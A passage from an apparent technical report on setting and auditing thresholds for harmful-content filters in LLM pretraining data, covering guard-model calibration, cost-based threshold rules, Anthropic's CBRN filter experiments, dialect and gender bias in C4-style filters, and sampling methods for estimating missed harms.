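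Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured this error for nine guardrail models. An ECE above 10% is usually considered poor, and every model's average was above that. The lowest averages were 14.4% for users' requests and 11.4% for chatbots' responses. The models were mostly overconfident, and several made most of their predictions with at least 90% confidence. A model could classify well and still be poorly calibrated. On requests designed to get past safety rules, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in the newer Qwen3Guard, which is among the strongest classifiers in its tests but has less reliable confidence estimates.

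A low ECE is also not enough for a developer who wants to use a threshold of 0.02, because ECE is an average over all levels of confidence. The developer needs to know what fraction of the documents with scores near 0.02 are harmful.

Scores can be misleading even when the detector was well calibrated on its training data, because harmful documents are usually far more common there than in the corpus. Elkan shows how to correct for this. The correction is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a document is harmful divided by the probability that it is harmless. If *b* is the base rate in the training data and *b′* the base rate in the corpus, then

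odds in the corpus = odds from the score × [*b′* ÷ (1 − *b′*)] ÷ [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)].

If a detector is trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, a score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 that a text from a similarly balanced set is harmful. The imaginary corpus has 199 harmless documents for every harmful one, so the same score there means odds of 9 to 199, a probability of about 4%. To remove every document with at least a 2% chance of being harmful, the developer would have to set the threshold on the raw score at about 0.80.

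The correction works only if the harmful and harmless documents in the corpus each resemble their counterparts in the training data. The correction also shows why a threshold means little without details of the detector. *Deep Ignorance* used a threshold of 0.0105 for the second stage of its filter, which removed about 5% of the documents from the last phase of pretraining. A threshold of 0.5 removed about 2%. Raising the threshold almost fiftyfold cut the removals by only about 60%, probably because the classifier gave most documents a score very close to 0 or 1.

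A document's length can matter too. This classifier read long documents in pieces, and the team removed a document if any piece scored above the threshold. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 10% of harmless ten-piece documents. Textbooks and review articles are therefore at greater risk of being wrongly removed than short posts.

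A developer can improve calibration with a labelled sample. One simple method is temperature scaling, which divides the model's internal scores by a constant to make its confidence less extreme. Liu and colleagues found that it helped guardrails judge chatbots' responses, but a different correction worked better for users' requests.

Another option is to skip calibration, add up the errors on a labelled sample at every possible threshold, weighted by severity, and choose the threshold with the lowest total. Elkan recommends finding the threshold by experiment for classifiers that rank examples well but give extreme probabilities. The sample needs the same base rate as the corpus, or its examples need to be reweighted to correct for the difference.

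The data used to set a threshold has to contain the same kind of material as the data being filtered. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) describes calibrated image detectors with thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless images. On new images from the same benchmark, one type of detector flagged 5.1% of the harmless ones on average. On a different benchmark, it flagged 19.5%.

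### The price of the last few catches

In the imaginary corpus, the original detector flags 90% of the harmful documents and 1% of the harmless ones. Suppose a lower threshold raises these figures to 98% and 5%.

| Threshold | Harmful documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Precision | Harmless documents lost per harmful one removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% | 2.2 |
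| Lower | 4,900 | 49,750 | 9% | 10.2 |
| Difference | 400 | 39,800 | 1% | 99.5 |

The lower threshold removes another 400 harmful documents, but also another 39,800 harmless ones. It is worth using only if keeping a harmful document is more than 99.5 times as bad as removing a harmless one.

The lower threshold removes an average of 10.2 harmless documents per harmful one. This is much lower than the ratio for the 400 extra catches alone, because the average includes the first 4,500 catches, which removed only about 2.2 harmless documents each. A developer who considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false exclusion could look at the average and wrongly conclude that the threshold should be lowered. If each false exclusion counts as 1 and each miss as 50, the errors total 34,950 at the original threshold (500 × 50 + 9,950) and 54,750 at the lower one (100 × 50 + 49,750). The total with no filter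 would be 250,000, so comparing the lower threshold only with no filter would make it look very successful.

The cost rule gives the same answer. The 40,200 additional documents have, on average, a 1% chance of being harmful, and this developer should remove only documents with at least a 2% chance. Some probably exceed 2%, so the best threshold may lie between the two settings.

### What other rules assume about costs

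Developers often choose a threshold without estimating costs, but every rule for choosing one implies something about them.

| Rule | How the developer sets the threshold | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 | Picks the threshold with the best F1 on labelled documents | A miss is only moderately worse than a false exclusion, and less so the better the detector |
| Removal budget | Removes the highest-scoring documents up to a fixed share of the corpus | The right amount to remove does not depend on how much is harmful |
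| Recall floor | Lowers the threshold until it catches, say, 98% of harmful documents | Any number of false exclusions is acceptable to reach the floor |
| Separate thresholds | Sets one for each category of harm | Errors in some categories are more costly than in others |

F1 gives false exclusions and missed harms equal weight in its formula, but that doesn't make 0.5 the best threshold. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that with calibrated scores, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the detector can reach. Putting this into the cost rule gives the implied cost of a miss:

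C_FN ÷ C_FP = (2 ÷ highest F1) − 1.

If the imaginary detector's original F1 of 0.46 were the highest it could reach, the threshold would be 0.23, and a miss would count as much as 3.3 false exclusions. For a detector with a highest F1 of 0.9, a miss would count as much as only 1.2. Missing a weapons protocol would therefore count for less as the detector improved, although the protocol would be just as dangerous.

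Lipton and colleagues also worked out that a detector that can't tell documents apart gets its highest expected F1 by flagging everything. On the imaginary corpus, that would mean deleting all 1,000,000 documents to reach an F1 of 0.01. Under the cost rule, with a miss treated as 50 times as bad as a false exclusion, the developer would delete none of them, because each has only a 0.5% chance of being harmful.

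Maximising F1 is a reasonable way to set a neutral threshold for comparing detectors, as Rathi and Radford did in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, but it is harder to defend as a safety decision. The same concern applies to guardrails. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) cautions that the threshold with the best F1 may not minimise harmful answers at an acceptable refusal rate.

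A removal budget needs no calibration, since the developer only has to rank the documents. *DETER* sets its medical filter this way. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) distinguishes decisions with a fixed number of items to flag from those where each item can be judged separately. A budget suits the first kind, for example when human reviewers have time to read 10,000 documents. Automatic deletion is usually the second kind, although a developer who is short of data may need to limit how much is deleted.

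A budget does not adjust to the amount of harmful text. A budget of 1% would remove 10,000 documents from the imaginary corpus. Only 5,000 documents are harmful, so at least half of those removed would be harmless, even with a perfect ranking. If 3% of the corpus were harmful, the same budget would leave at least 20,000 harmful documents in place.

A recall floor makes most sense when a few missed documents could do serious damage. *Deep Ignorance* deliberately erred towards over-filtering. Its keyword list caught 98% of the hazardous biology documents in a test set, with 44% precision. More than a third of the test documents were about hazardous biology, so the 44% is a poor guide to precision on ordinary web pages. Used alone, the list removed 8.4% of all documents from the main phase of pretraining. Before adopting a floor, a developer should work out how many more harmless documents would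 be removed to gain the last few percentage points of recall, as in the table for the imaginary corpus.

Instead of setting a recall floor, developers can limit the share of harmless text that the filter may remove. This protects useful material, but once the filter reaches the limit, it can't remove any more harmless text to catch the harmful text it still misses, however severe the harm.

The rule for weighing misses against false exclusions gives each category its own threshold. A developer who considers a missed page of insults five times as bad as a false exclusion, and a missed weapons protocol 1,000 times as bad, would set thresholds of 17% and 0.1%. This works only if the scores are calibrated within each category. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier with five categories, reports that on unfamiliar text the classifier still ranked examples well in most categories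 but gave harmful ones probabilities that were much too low. With thresholds chosen on familiar text, the classifier would miss many harmful examples.

Choosing the threshold with the best F1 for each category can cause over-filtering. Lipton and colleagues studied a system that assigned 26,853 subject labels to medical articles. When a classifier lacks the information to recognise a rare label, the threshold with the best F1 makes it assign that label frequently. A safety filter tuned this way could remove more harmless text in the category it recognises worst than in any other.

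### When harms add up unevenly

The calculations so far assume that every missed document does the same damage. That may be roughly true of insults, but a model can combine what it learns from many documents, so the damage from each missed document may depend on how many others the filter missed.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on simple stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish. They filtered out the Spanish stories but deliberately left some in, as an imperfect detector would. The first few stories left in mattered most, and were enough to make the model much better at predicting Spanish. If dangerous knowledge works like this, raising recall from 50% to 60% does little to keep a model from learning it, while raising recall from 98% to nearly 100% helps a great deal. The last 400 catches in the imaginary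 corpus could then be worth the heavy over-filtering they require.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found almost the reverse. They mixed invented biographies with web text and tested whether models remembered details such as birthplaces and employers. A model with 410 million parameters remembered almost nothing when biographies made up 30% or less of the data, but got about 80% of the details right at 40%. Longer training barely helped. When biographies made up 20% of the data, a model with 70 million parameters still remembered almost nothing after seeing each one about 3,000 times.

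Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. Training uses that capacity for whatever reduces the model's overall error most, and rare facts reduce it too little to be learned until they become common enough. Missed documents would do almost no damage below that critical share, but a few more could do a lot near it.

The two results probably differ because of what the models had to learn. A language has regular patterns that a model can pick up from a few stories, whereas each biography contains arbitrary facts that it has to memorise. Hazardous knowledge includes both general methods and specific details, so neither experiment shows how its harms accumulate. The shares in the biography experiment were also far higher than the share of weapons knowledge in any ordinary corpus, but the critical share falls as models get larger. A threshold that prevents a small test model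 from learning the subject may therefore fail with a larger one.

False exclusions can also affect some subjects more than others. If a harmless subject is already rare, removing half of its documents could push it below the critical share, and the model might learn almost none of it.

A stricter filter may also add little safety. *Deep Ignorance* used a strict filter in the main phase of pretraining, then compared a strict and a lenient filter for the last phase. The strict filter removed 9.4% of documents in the last phase and the lenient one 5.0%. The models' average scores on hazardous biology were almost the same, at 29.9% and 30.4%, compared with 39.7% without filtering. On general knowledge, the strictly filtered model scored 55.5% and the leniently filtered one 57.9%. This gap is harder to interpret, because the unfiltered model scored 56.1%, lower than the leniently filtered one.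 Random variation or the documents used as replacements may explain part of the gap.

Adding up the harm from each misclassified document can't capture these effects, so a developer who can afford it should train models on data filtered at several thresholds and test what each model has learned.

### Anthropic's weapons filter

Chen and colleagues did this at Anthropic in 2025 with a filter for CBRN weapons content. They first built several detectors:

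| Detector | How it worked | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model learned from labelled harmful and harmless text | Moderate |
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet applied a written CBRN constitution, in two versions | High |
| Holdout loss | Flagged a document if a model specialised in CBRN text predicted it much better than an ordinary model did | High |
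| FastText | A bag-of-words classifier that also used pairs of words | Very low |
| Named entities | Measured how densely a document used names from a list of CBRN terms | Lowest |

The team had no labelled documents for testing the detectors, so it had Claude write some. Claude produced the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. A version of Claude that does not refuse requests produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The prompted classifier performed slightly better than the fine-tuned one on these documents.

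Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used the fine-tuned classifier for the main scan and tested three filters. One used that classifier alone, one added the prompted classifier as a second step, and one also flagged documents using the list of names. The team then pretrained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, drawing the filtered data from a larger pool so that both sets had the same number of examples.

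The list of names did not consistently improve the filter, perhaps because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most of the same documents. Adding the prompted classifier made the filter worse despite its higher F1, which the team attributed to unrealistic test documents or the limits of a written rule.

The two-step design may also have contributed. If the two classifiers worked as a cascade, the second could lower recall but not raise it. That would explain a weaker filter, but not why WMDP scores rose slightly above the unfiltered level. Even a filter that missed everything would leave scores unchanged. The rise may be random, or the models may have learned something useful for the test from the replacement documents.

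To compare thresholds, the team plotted each model's hazardous knowledge against its useful abilities, both relative to a model trained without filtering. For multiple-choice tests, the relative score was

(accuracy with filtering − chance) ÷ (accuracy without filtering − chance).

For prose and code, the team used perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. The relative score was 2 minus the ratio of the filtered model's perplexity to the unfiltered model's, so a 3% increase in perplexity gave a score of 0.97. Each threshold produced one point on the curves. With an ideal filter, the model's relative score would be far below 1 on WMDP and close to 1 on everything else.

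The fine-tuned classifier did well by this standard. Its curves showed no apparent loss in prose, code, general knowledge, or chemistry and biology. The results for mathematics were noisier, with gains at some thresholds and losses at others.

Chen and colleagues highlighted a threshold of 0.939. At that setting, a medium-sized model's accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and none of the harmless abilities dropped significantly. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would give 25%. Filtering therefore reduced the model's margin above chance from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points, which they report as a 33% reduction.

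In absolute terms, the score fell by 2.9 percentage points, or 29 correct answers per 1,000 questions. Subtracting chance is sensible, because a model that picks answers at random will get some right whatever the filter removes. But it also makes a small change look large when the unfiltered model scored close to chance. If each model picked at random whenever it couldn't produce the answer, the unfiltered model could answer about 12% of the questions without guessing, and the filtered one about 8%.

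The 33% reduction is also uncertain. Each accuracy has a margin of ±0.4 points, and if these margins are standard errors, the reduction has a standard error of about 5 or 6 percentage points. The team seems to have chosen the threshold from results on the same questions, which may make the filter look slightly better than it would on new ones.

*Deep Ignorance* reports a larger effect on a subset of WMDP's biology questions that excludes those a model can answer through shortcuts. Its strictest filter lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 35.4%, a 42% reduction by Chen and colleagues' formula. The paper's unfiltered model had more hazardous knowledge, so there was more to remove.

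Without calibration, the threshold of 0.939 is weak evidence of how the team weighed missing harmful documents against losing harmless ones, even though it sounds lenient. Read as a probability, it would mean that losing a harmless document is 15 times as bad as missing a harmful one, which would be an odd judgement about weapons. If the classifier was instead calibrated on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, the implied judgement would depend on how much of the corpus is harmful. If 0.5% were harmful, a miss would be about 13 times as bad as a false exclusion, and if 0.05% were harmful, about 130 times as bad.

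## Checking what was wrongly removed

A developer chooses a filter's threshold using estimates from a labelled sample, and those estimates can be wrong if the corpus contains kinds of text the sample lacked. After running the filter, the developer can check what it removed. False exclusions tend to cluster, so an audit has to count the harmless documents removed and identify what they were about and who wrote them.

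### How to audit a filter

An audit might go as follows:

1. Keep every removed document, along with its score and the word or passage that triggered the removal.
2. Draw a random sample of the removed documents, then add more from subjects, dialects and groups that the random sample barely covers.
3. Have at least two people judge each document against the harm definition without seeing its score. They should read whatever unit the filter removes, which is usually a whole page. Mixing in some kept documents stops them from assuming that everything they read is suspect.
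4. Compare removal rates across groups, dialects and subjects.
5. Train one model on the filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and test both on harmless subjects close to the forget domain.

In the imaginary corpus from earlier sections, the original filter removes 14,450 documents, of which 31% are harmful. If people judge a random sample of 400 removed documents, their estimate of the filter's precision will usually be within about 4.5 percentage points of the true figure. But if only 72 of the removed documents (0.5%) are in a particular dialect, the sample will contain about two of them. The auditor can add the other 70, as long as the dialect's documents together count towards the overall estimate only in proportion to their share of all removals.

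General benchmarks are a poor substitute for the fifth step. The word list in *Alignment Pretraining* flagged more than 9% of the pretraining data because its developers prioritized catching text about AI over avoiding false alarms, yet the models' scores on capability benchmarks stayed comparable. A developer would have to test neighbouring subjects, such as robotics or science fiction, to find out what else the models had lost.

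If an audit finds a cluster of false exclusions, the developer can label some of those documents as harmless and retrain the detector. *Deep Ignorance* included ordinary biology documents, labelled by experts, in its second-stage classifier's training examples from the start, to reduce false alarms close to the forget domain.

### What C4's word list removed

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared Google's C4 corpus with a version built without its list of obscenities. The list was originally made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. It removed 8% of the documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion). The removed pages were therefore about three times as long as the kept ones on average, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

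The team sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a small hand-checked sample, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual, and several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

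The best-known result is that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

These rates depend on a program that classified each document by dialect, and it is often wrong. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American English to check 1,054 C4 texts that the program had picked out. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the program rated 50–60% likely to be in it, but in only 23% of those rated at least 90% likely. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The 42% is therefore partly a removal rate for keyword lists, and the true rate for natural writing in the dialect is unknown.

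Deas and colleagues used a different program to look for 17 grammatical features of the dialect, such as "he be driving", and found that all of them were rarer after the word list was applied. They also tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters, most of which were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American English.

C4 also shows that a filter can wrongly remove some texts in a group's dialect and wrongly keep others. According to Deas and colleagues, more than a quarter of the dialect texts still in the corpus may be inappropriate for a model to imitate, although their annotators agreed very little about which ones.

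### Effects on trained models

Removal rates don't show whether a model gets worse at handling a group's language. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested for this effect in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, using four methods of making GPT-2 less toxic. One method trained the model further on harmless comments, and the other three steered or screened its output.

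A steering method called PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Without GeDi, another steering method, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. With GeDi at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. The tweets in the two dialects were equivalent, so a difference in subject can't explain the gap.

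Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to the labelled comments that all four methods rely on, because annotators unfamiliar with the dialect too often marked it as toxic. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a similar bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) filtered a pretraining corpus, which none of the methods above did. They scored C4 with Perspective API and trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the documents that remained at three thresholds. A threshold of 0.2 kept 85% of the documents, 0.1 kept 57%, and 0.05 kept 22%. Only 0.6% of C4 scored 0.5 or higher, so by Perspective API's estimate, nearly everything these filters removed was probably harmless.

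The strictest filter left the model about as good at predicting C4 text as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Filtering raised the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) more on text associated with some groups than others. The unfiltered model predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for women. Text about Hispanic Americans had the largest increase of any ethnic group, although the unfiltered model had predicted it best. Loss also rose more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in White-aligned English.

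A small increase in loss doesn't prove that a group is unaffected. Welbl and colleagues showed this for filters that screen a model's output. If such a filter accepts every possible text with a probability of at least *ε*, the loss per token on a text of *n* tokens can rise by at most

−(ln *ε*) ÷ *n*.

Suppose a filter lets through only one in 100 texts about female actors. The model would almost never write about these women, but its loss on a text of 100 tokens would rise by no more than 0.046 per token, about 2% of the unfiltered model's usual loss. Welbl and colleagues think similar concerns apply to filtered training data, so an auditor should also read what the model writes about each group.

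Using the same detector to filter text and to check for wrongly removed text can hide errors. When models had been strongly detoxified, human raters found that most of their outputs with high Perspective toxicity scores were not toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 30% of the most strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5. Perspective also rated that model's continuations of African American English tweets as more toxic than its continuations of White-aligned ones, while human raters found little difference.

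### Losses by gender and origin

In their comparison of seven filters, Stranisci and Hardmeier also measured how often each one removed mentions of people of different genders and origins. They used five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 128,000 mentions. The table gives the percentage of mentions each filter removed. "Post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in the West, such as African Americans.

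| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
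| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

Each of the five harm filters removed a larger share of mentions for a group of women than for any other group. The gap is negligible for Perspective API, at about four mentions per sample, but profanity-check removed mentions of Western women four times as often as mentions of Western men.

The harm filters removed so little that they hardly changed the overall gender balance. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and 21.2% after filtering with C4's word list. The OpenWebText quality filter, which isn't designed to detect harm, raised women's share to about 24.7%. A developer who audits only the harm filter can therefore overlook the filter that affects representation most.

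Averages also don't show which women the filters removed. Among Western women, the harm filters most often removed pornographic actors, an occupation that wasn't among the five most common in the unfiltered text. Much of the gender gap may therefore come from the filters removing pornography, as their developers intended. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that such removals aren't necessarily bad.

### Disagreement between filters and guardrails

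In June 2026 the same two researchers and three colleagues published *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, which compares four pretraining filters with three guardrail models. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the academic model MD-Judge, each with about 8 billion parameters.

The systems often disagreed about the same sentences. Among the guardrails, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed most, with a kappa of 0.60, but each reached only 0.30 to 0.34 with Llama Guard. This is probably because the models follow different definitions of harm. Llama Guard's definition comes from Meta's usage policy and gives a lot of weight to privacy and intellectual property.

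Of the four filters, C4's word list agreed most with the guardrails (0.25 to 0.50), while the other three agreed only weakly with any of them. A developer who uses both a filter and a guardrail may therefore be enforcing two different definitions of harm, which are most likely to overlap on text about sex.

The audit also compared how often each system flagged sentences that mention transgender and cisgender people.

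| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The percentages are high because they cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter flagged. They don't mean that C4's word list removes three quarters of all sentences about transgender people.

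This choice can also create a gap between groups where none exists. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, and a word list flags 100 in each. Other filters flag another 100 sentences about the first group but only 30 about the second. Among sentences that some filter flagged, the word list's rate is 50% for the first group (100 of 200) and 77% for the second (100 of 130), even though it flags 1% of all sentences about each group. The gap in the actual data may well be genuine, since Dodge and colleagues also found that C4's list removed many pages about sexual orientation. But to measure it, the auditor needs each system's flag rate on all sentences about each group.

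Mentions of Central Americans need a similar check. Three of the seven systems flagged at least 95.9% of them, while Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1%. Each of these systems treated nearly all the mentions the same way, which could be because many came from near-identical pages, such as advertisements for escorts, rather than because of the nationality itself.

The researchers then ran the guardrails on 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. Each guardrail marked 1.5% to 4.2% of them as unsafe. Over two thirds of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters covers. Qwen3Guard's largest categories were non-violent illegal acts and politically sensitive topics. MD-Judge gave 2,948 sentences a label that includes toxicity, which three of the filters cover. Some of these are probably missed harms, but a guardrail's verdict doesn't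 prove that a sentence is harmful.

### How much would people have kept?

Two linguistics undergraduates judged 500 of the sentences in this audit. They would have kept 88.5% of those a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those a guardrail had flagged. There are several reasons not to generalize the first figure to the whole web, which would imply that the filters' precision is below 12%.

The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, and these are more likely to be false alarms. For example, suppose people would keep 98% of disputed sentences but only half of those that both kinds of system flag. If 80% of the sample is disputed, people would keep 88% of it. But if only 40% of the flagged sentences on the web are disputed, they would keep 69% of flagged sentences overall. Auditors can oversample disputed cases, as long as they weight the results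 to match the corpus before reporting an overall rate.

The two students also disagreed on 15% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.46. How the team counted those sentences could change the result by several percentage points.

The students also judged sentences in isolation, while a filter like C4's removes whole pages. A harmless sentence from a pornographic page was wrongly removed only if the page should have been kept. The students weighed the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, without a written definition of harm, and their reasons conflicted. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the sentences treated sex workers as commodities, but wanted to keep 22 others, including an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad", so that sex workers would remain visible.

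The audit's finding that these filters wrongly exclude many documents is still probably correct. Regrading by Minder and colleagues, which did not oversample disagreements, also suggests this. Claude gave a lower score to 85% of the documents that SafeLM had scored 3, the lowest score that counted as harmful. After weighting by how common each score was, these documents and the benign ones scored 5 make up more than 60% of everything the filter treated as harmful, even if none of the documents scored 4 were false alarms.

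### Unequal rates and unequal errors

To check a filter for bias, an auditor should measure what share of the *harmless* text about each group it removed. Overall removal rates can differ between groups even when the filter is unbiased. For example, if pornography mentions women more often than men, a perfect pornography filter will remove a larger share of the mentions of women.

Even this share can differ between groups when the detector is equally precise for both. Rearranging the earlier formula for precision gives the share of harmless documents flagged by mistake:

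*f* = [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × *r*,

where *b* is the group's base rate and *r* the recall. If precision and recall are the same for two groups, *f* must be higher for the group with the higher base rate.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits this result to a 2017 paper by Chouldechova and works through an example in which a given score means the same probability in both groups. At a threshold of 0.50, precision is similar (73.1% in group A and 68.5% in group B), but the classifier wrongly flags 26.7% of the negative cases in group A and only 9.3% in group B. These figures imply base rates of about 50% and 30%. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.30 makes the false positive rates almost equal, but only by raising group B's to 26.9%. A text filter adjusted this way would discard more of group B's harmless writing without recovering any of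 group A's.

Losing harmless text matters whatever the cause, because a model can't learn from what the filter removed, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the detector reacts to a dialect or an identity word, it needs better labels. If harmless pages about a group are hard to separate from a large amount of abuse aimed at that group, the developer may need a better detector or a higher threshold for that kind of text.

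Swapping identity words can show whether a detector reacts to the word itself. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, used 421 sentence templates, each filled in for seven groups, to test four recent language models as hate-speech classifiers. For each group they calculated

excess error = average over templates of (error for this group − average error for the other six groups).

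One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people in the full test set, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. On identical sentences, the excess was only 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8). Eight of the 13 statements about Black people that it wrongly flagged used slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed, and the test set includes reclaimed slurs only for some groups. Most of the gap in the full test set therefore came from differences in the sentences used for each group. Wrongly flagging reclaimed slurs still harms the speakers who use them, but a swap test can't measure that harm because the other groups have no equivalent sentence.

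In the same test, two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. A detector can therefore remove too much harmless text about women and still be worse at recognising hatred of women than hatred of other groups. The templates are short and artificial, so developers should use swap tests alongside human checks of pages the filter actually removed.

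### What developers should publish

Outsiders can run few of these checks on most models. In a survey of 55 technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier identified eight ways of keeping harmful text out of a corpus: using only authoritative sources, collecting pages through signals such as Reddit votes, quality classifiers, toxicity classifiers, word lists and similar rules, blocked web addresses, human review, and internal safety policies. They found no description of any such filtering for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

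The survey also found that disclosure had declined. Developers of early models such as BERT didn't filter for harm. Around 2021, several teams published their filters and data, but most later reports describe filtering only in general terms. The newest models in the survey date from 2024, and some research projects since then have disclosed much more, including *Deep Ignorance*, which released its data and models.

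For an outsider to check a filter, the developer should publish at least:

- the harm definition and the annotators' guidelines
- the detector, its version, its threshold and the unit of text it removes
- the number of documents and tokens removed, by website and subject
- how the auditors chose their sample, who judged it, how often they agreed, and the precision they found
- removal and false-exclusion rates for each group and dialect, with an estimate of how often the program that assigned the groups was wrong
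- scores of filtered and unfiltered models on harmless subjects near the forget domain

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* likewise recommends releasing word lists together with figures on how often they flag each identity group.

For offensive speech, developers can go further and release the excluded text. Dodge and colleagues published three versions of C4, one with almost no filtering, one filtered without the word list, and the final one, along with a searchable index. This let Deas and colleagues check the dialect figures four years later and find the weakness in them.

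A developer can't safely do the same with a weapons filter, because the removed text would be a ready-made collection of hazardous material. The developer can instead publish the counts and error rates, release examples that experts have confirmed to be harmless, and let vetted outside auditors draw their own sample from the rest of the removed text.

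## Checking what was missed

Missed harms are harder to find than false exclusions because they are scattered through the text that the filter kept. In the imaginary corpus, where 500 of the 985,550 kept documents are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 will contain no harmful documents about 60% of the time. An auditor has to read about 5,900 randomly chosen documents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

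### Estimating the number of misses

If an auditor reads *n* random documents from those the filter kept and finds none harmful, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 ÷ *n* of the kept documents are harmful. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because, if a share *p* of the kept documents is harmful, the chance of finding no harmful document among *n* random ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, this chance falls to 5% once *n* × *p* reaches about 3.

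The filter in the example removed 4,500 harmful documents, so each limit on the misses also gives a lower limit on recall.

| Documents read without finding harm | Harmful documents that could remain | Recall could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,960 | 60% |
| 5,900 | 500 | 90% |
| 65,000 | 45 | 99% |

A clean sample of 1,000 is thus weak evidence. Larger samples are also limited by readers' mistakes. A reader who wrongly marks one in 1,000 harmless documents as harmful will raise about 65 false alarms in a sample of 65,000, and a tired reader may miss the few real cases.

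Sampling near the threshold finds misses much faster. Suppose 20,000 kept documents scored just below the threshold, and 400 of the 500 misses are among them. A reader who checks 1,000 of these will find about 20 harmful ones, enough to estimate the total in this group and to retrain the detector. But the other 100 misses are among the 965,550 documents that scored far below the threshold. A sample of 1,000 from this group will usually contain none of them, and by the rule of three, the group could then still contain as many as 2,900 misses. Sampling near the threshold therefore helps improve a detector, but it gives little evidence that the detector misses few harmful documents overall.

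A second detector can find some of the confident misses if it works differently from the first. It can also help to estimate how many harmful documents both have missed, using a method that biologists developed for counting wild animals:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both.

If detector A finds 4,500 harmful documents, detector B finds 4,000, and 3,600 documents are in both sets, the estimated total is 5,000. B found 3,600 of A's 4,500, or 80%, so its 4,000 are probably about 80% of all harmful documents. People have to check the flagged documents first, because false alarms would distort all three counts.

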